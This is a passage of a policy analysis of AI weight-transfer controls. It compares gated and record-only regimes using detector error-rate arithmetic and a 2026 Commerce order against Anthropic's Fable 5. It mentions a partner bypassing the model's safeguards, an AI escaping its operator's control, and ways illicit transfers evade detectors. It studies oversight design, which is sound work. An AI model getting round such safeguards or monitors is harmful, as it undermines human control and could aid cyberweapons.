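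Bloomberg published the letter four days later. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce had used an "is informed" notice, a tool for telling one company, privately and in writing, that it now needs a license for a particular export. These notices come under the Export Administration Regulations, which implement the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Commerce cited two provisions:

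- **15 CFR 744.22**, a regulation about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela.
- **50 USC 4817(b)(1)**, a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The order fit the regulation poorly, because the regulation concerns a few countries and the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere. Commerce also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind. Export law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but a person who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release. Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, but the same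 regulations don't treat handing over a finished program as a release, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out its source code. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

The legal position is much clearer for weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. An order covering only the weights would not have affected ordinary users, since Fable 5's weights stay on Anthropic's servers when people use it. It would still have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

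The factual basis is still disputed. According to Rozenshtein, the government says that a trusted partner showed how to get around Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic refused to repair or withdraw the model. Anthropic maintained that the demonstration found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

Commerce then lifted the restrictions in stages. By 27 June it had exempted a list of approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) dates the end of the full directive to 30 June, and *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's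 Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that access began to return the next day. The stop had lasted 18 days. Astral Codex Ten adds that Anthropic had to promise further safeguards first.

Commerce could not switch anything off itself. The order took effect quickly because Anthropic obeyed it, and an operator that refused might have kept running for some time. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully and swiftly cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. If the companies involved didn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Even a successful order to cut grid power might not stop the system, because on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

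### One detector in two regimes

No known trial has directly compared a gated regime with a record-only regime. The Fable 5 order controlled user access, not weight transfers, and nobody ran a record-only regime alongside it. A calculation can at least separate the effect of the power to stop transfers from the effect of a better detector.

Suppose operators make 1,000 weight transfers a month, and one is illicit. Both regimes use the same detector, which raises an alarm for 90% of illicit transfers and 1% of lawful ones. In an average month it gives:

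Real alarms = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

False alarms = 999 × 0.01 = 9.99

Share of alarms that are real = 0.9 / 10.89 = 8.3%, or about one in twelve

In the gated regime, every alarm stops a transfer, so the gate stops the illicit transfer nine times in ten, along with about ten lawful ones each month. Recording stops no transfers, and the verifier receives the same 11 alarms and has to work out which, if any, is real.

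| Measure | Gated regime | Record-only regime |
|---|---|---|
| Missed transfers | 0.1 illicit transfers a month go through unnoticed | The same 0.1 go through unnoticed, and 0.9 go through with an alarm |
| Wrongful stops | About 10 a month | None, but about 10 lawful senders face questions |
| Detection delay against time to irreversible harm | The decision comes first, so lawful transfers may have to wait | The alarm may come after the copy is complete |
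| Resistance to abuse | Whoever controls the gate can shut out a rival or a critic | Whoever holds the log can misuse its secrets but can't stop anyone |
| Willingness to join | Members give up control but know that others can be stopped too | Members give up only information, but get no power to stop others |

Whether the gate is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The gate stops about 11 lawful transfers (9.99 / 0.9) for each illicit one it catches. If stopping a lawful transfer does one unit of harm, an illicit transfer must do more than 11 units for the gate to be better than doing nothing. If people who read the record could undo half the harm afterwards, an illicit transfer would have to do more than 22 units for the gate to be better than the record. These figures leave out the work of investigating alarms, which is the same in both regimes.

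This ratio gets worse as illicit transfers become rarer. If one transfer in 10,000 were illicit, instead of one in 1,000, the gate would stop about 111 lawful transfers for each illicit one. The theft of a leading model could easily do more than 111 times as much harm as a delayed delivery, so the gate might still be worthwhile for such a model, though probably not for a small, older one.

A second check would help both regimes. If it had the same error rates as the first and were independent of it, only 0.1 lawful transfers a month would fail both, while 81% of illicit ones would. The verifier can take a week over the second check in a record-only regime without delaying anyone, but in a gated regime the sender has to wait for the result.

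How long a stop lasts matters as much as how often it happens. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and if it was right about the facts, a single wrongful stop affected all of them for up to 18 days. Smaller mistakes can also add up. Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's chip rules to American controls on addictive medicines and argues that such rules are an ordinary part of economic life. It also says that under the medicine controls, patients frequently miss prescriptions because of paperwork problems, and severe shortages occasionally occur.

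### Is a gate more reliable?

A system that can block transfers is clearly better than recording at preventing the transfers that pass through it. Recording can't undo a copy, and over a fast connection the copy is complete before anyone could respond to an alarm.

A power to stop transfers can also improve the record, as browsers' checks did for the certificate logs. If no file can leave without an approved entry, no transfer goes unrecorded because someone forgot to log it.

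But neither advantage applies to transfers that bypass the gate. Suppose half of all illicit transfers leave on a drive that someone carries out. The detector on the cable would miss them, so the gate would stop 45% of illicit transfers instead of 90%, and the record would reveal the same 45%. Likewise, no license or kill switch would reach chips that governments can't find. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, which would leave 1.5% out of reach.

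Both regimes are also vulnerable to false entries. An official who approves a transfer to Company B knows only what the entry and the accompanying evidence show. If Company B is a front for another buyer, the official may unknowingly approve a transfer to that buyer, just as the record would list the wrong receiver.

When a gate stops a transfer, the sender learns at once that the detector noticed something, whereas a verifier that only records transfers can investigate an alarm without alerting the sender. If the sender could keep trying to get past the gate, with an independent 10% chance of success each time, it would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. The gate's operator would therefore have to suspend a sender after an alarm, which makes a false alarm more harmful to an honest sender.

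The designers also have to decide whether the gate closes or stays open when it breaks down. If it closes, all 1,000 transfers stop, including urgent ones. If it stays open, the regime can only record transfers until somebody repairs the gate, provided the log still works.

So gates are more reliable at preventing transfers, but not at finding the ones that both regimes miss. Suppose a government has a detector that covers half of all routes and must choose between adding a stop power and extending the detector to the other half. On these figures, adding the stop power would stop 45% of illicit transfers, while extending the detector would stop none but reveal 90%. The stop power will often be better for weights, because their loss is hard to reverse. Extending the detector could be better for training runs, which leave more time to respond.

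### Abuse of the power

The Fable 5 case also shows that few people may need to agree before the government stops a transfer. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licenses, but they don't have to sign off on an "is informed" letter.

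In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House asked whether Commerce had followed the Act's procedure for consulting other agencies and the public before naming an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked what would have to happen before Commerce lifted the order, who would decide, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. For people to trust a power to stop transfers, the government would have to answer these questions before first using it.

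Critics suspected favoritism or revenge. An article from the think tank CEPA notes that the government had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, and that Anthropic was already in separate litigation with the same administration. It describes the order as a response to a company's complaint made less than a day earlier. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it followed the government's own evaluation of the risks. Outsiders can't judge the motive without seeing the evaluation, but the law let one department stop a company's main product by private letter regardless of motive.

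A record-only body has less power to abuse, although it could leak trade secrets or publish its findings selectively. Records could also help restrain an agency that has the power to stop transfers. If Commerce had to enter each stop order in a tamper-evident log, with the reason, the evidence and the date, Congress could check whether Commerce treated similar models alike. The letter to Anthropic became public only because Bloomberg obtained it.

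Plan A offers another kind of protection through shared control, in which each government would regulate its own companies and its rival could check the results. That might prevent one government from secretly favoring its own companies. But Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that both governments would still have to trust the declarations of computing power, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. Either government could also threaten a halt to gain leverage in an unrelated quarrel.

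### Who would join?

Supporters of record-only regimes can argue that a weaker system with many members may achieve more than a strong one with few. This is plausible, because an operator risks much less by disclosing a transfer than by letting a rival state block it. Whether a record-only system is enough depends on what happens after it raises an alarm.

Let p_g be the share of illicit transfers that come from members of a gated regime, and p_r the share that come from members of a record-only regime. With the same detector, the gate prevents 0.9 × p_g of the harm. The record prevents 0.9 × p_r × a, where a is the share of the harm that others can still prevent after an alarm. The record therefore does better only if:

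a > p_g / p_r

If the gate covers 40% of illicit transfers and the record covers 90%, others must prevent more than 44% of the harm after an alarm for recording to prevent more harm than the gate. That might be realistic for training runs, but it seems unlikely for copied weights. Both coverage shares are likely to be small, because people planning an illicit transfer have good reason to avoid both systems.

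There is little evidence that operators or states would join a record-only regime in large numbers. The UN's arms register can't stop any delivery, yet most states don't report to it. A power to stop transfers can attract members, because each gains some assurance that the others will stop too. Astral Codex Ten argues that China might accept Plan A because it is losing the AI race and an enforced tie would improve its position. A record would give China no such benefit. Even so, Rodriguez and Cox report that the people who wrote Plan A see only a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt it or something like it.

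Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected to the June order because the order met none of those conditions.

The American framework for sharing models shows how a voluntary system can depend on a power to restrict models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. When a member of Congress doubted that the next developer would come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models, S&P Global reports. Participation might rise for that reason, but we could infer little from it about how many companies would join a regime without such a power.

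### Delay without refusal

A middle option is to slow every transfer so that other people have time to act on the record. Because no official decides which transfers go ahead, there is much less opportunity for favoritism.

One version is a waiting period. Company A logs the transfer to Company B, and the file may leave only after, say, 72 hours. The other version is a fixed speed limit on egress. At 10 megabytes per second, the example model takes 28 hours to leave. In both cases, a response can prevent the transfer only if:

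detection delay + time to respond < waiting period + time to copy

If an alarm comes after one hour, a second check takes 24 hours and a court needs 36 hours to issue an order, the order comes after 61 hours. A 72-hour waiting period would be long enough, but a speed limit of 10 megabytes per second alone would not. At 1 megabyte per second, copying takes 11.6 days, long enough for a much slower court to act.

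Somebody must still be willing and able to act. Company B could refuse the file, or Company A's board could cancel the transfer. If the receiver were foreign, Commerce could send another "is informed" letter, and it would have a stronger legal case for weights than it had for access to Fable 5. Officials would need to prepare in advance, because 72 hours is a short time to start from nothing. When Commerce wrote to Anthropic, it had already evaluated the model.

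A waiting period also delays every transfer. Making all 1,000 transfers wait three days causes 3,000 days of delay a month, while ten wrongful stops of 18 days each would cause only 180. Much of the waiting would be harmless because companies can schedule most deliveries, but it would harm an operator that urgently needed to send out a repaired model. An exemption for emergencies would help, but dishonest operators could claim it too.

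A low speed limit works better for research sites that rarely send out weights than for a company that makes many deliveries. Sending 1,000 copies of the example model a month would keep 39 connections busy day and night if each were limited to 10 megabytes per second.

Holding only the transfers that set off an alarm would cause less delay. Eleven three-day holds a month would add up to 33 days. This is still a power to stop transfers, but each hold ends automatically unless a court or regulator extends it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the United States has no standard process for evaluating the risks of such models and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. A short hold on one transfer would be far more proportionate than an 18-day shutdown for every user.

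A three-day waiting period affects only operators that announce their transfers, because a thief won't announce one. A speed limit also slows thieves, as long as the weights leave by cable.
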